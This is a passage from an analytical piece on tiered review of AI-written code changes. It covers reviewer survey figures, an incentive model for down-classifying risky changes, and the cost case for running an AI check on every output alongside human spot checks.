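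Reviewers seem to want tiers. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, about 74 percent would accept a low-risk cleanup by an AI without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. Only about 5 percent would accept a change to login or security code under the same conditions. For changes written by people, the figures were 86 and 8 percent, so the kind of change mattered far more than who wrote it.

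#### A cheaper strict check

Making the strict check cheaper reduces the cost of over-classification, and it also weakens the motive to down-classify. In the incentive model, a lower class pays when the saving S is greater than p × F, the chance of being caught times the loss that follows. The loss therefore has to be at least S ÷ p to remove the motive. Suppose a strict check costs $50 when an engineer does it and $0.50 when an AI does it equally well, and that random re-checks are the only way to get caught:

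| Strict check | S | p | Loss needed to remove the motive (S ÷ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By an engineer, on 1% of the light tier | $50 | 1% | $5,000 |
| By an AI, on 1% of the light tier | $0.50 | 1% | $50 |
| By an AI, for the same total cost as the engineers | $0.50 | nearly 100% | about $0.50 |

The last row follows from the daily budget. Ninety-six checks at $50 cost $4,800, which would pay for 9,600 checks at $0.50, almost enough to cover all 9,614 outputs in the light tier. A cheaper check therefore both reduces the saving from down-classification and raises the chance of catching it.

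The loss can be something other than a fine. At Meta, a runbook that causes a production incident loses automatic approval until it has a clean 60-day record. The people who rely on it lose some time, but they aren't accused of anything.

S also includes the wait and the risk of a false rejection, so people keep much of their motive to down-classify if a cheap check takes a day or often blocks good work. The wait can be long. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so they presumably mean that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long.

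An AI check will probably be worse than the best human check, but it can still be worth running on every output. If ten dangerous outputs were misplaced in the light tier each day and the AI check missed a tenth of them, running it on the whole tier would stop nine a day. A perfect check on a random 1 percent of the tier would stop only about one every ten days. The operator would still need to run the better human check on a random sample, because that is the only way to find out what the AI check misses.
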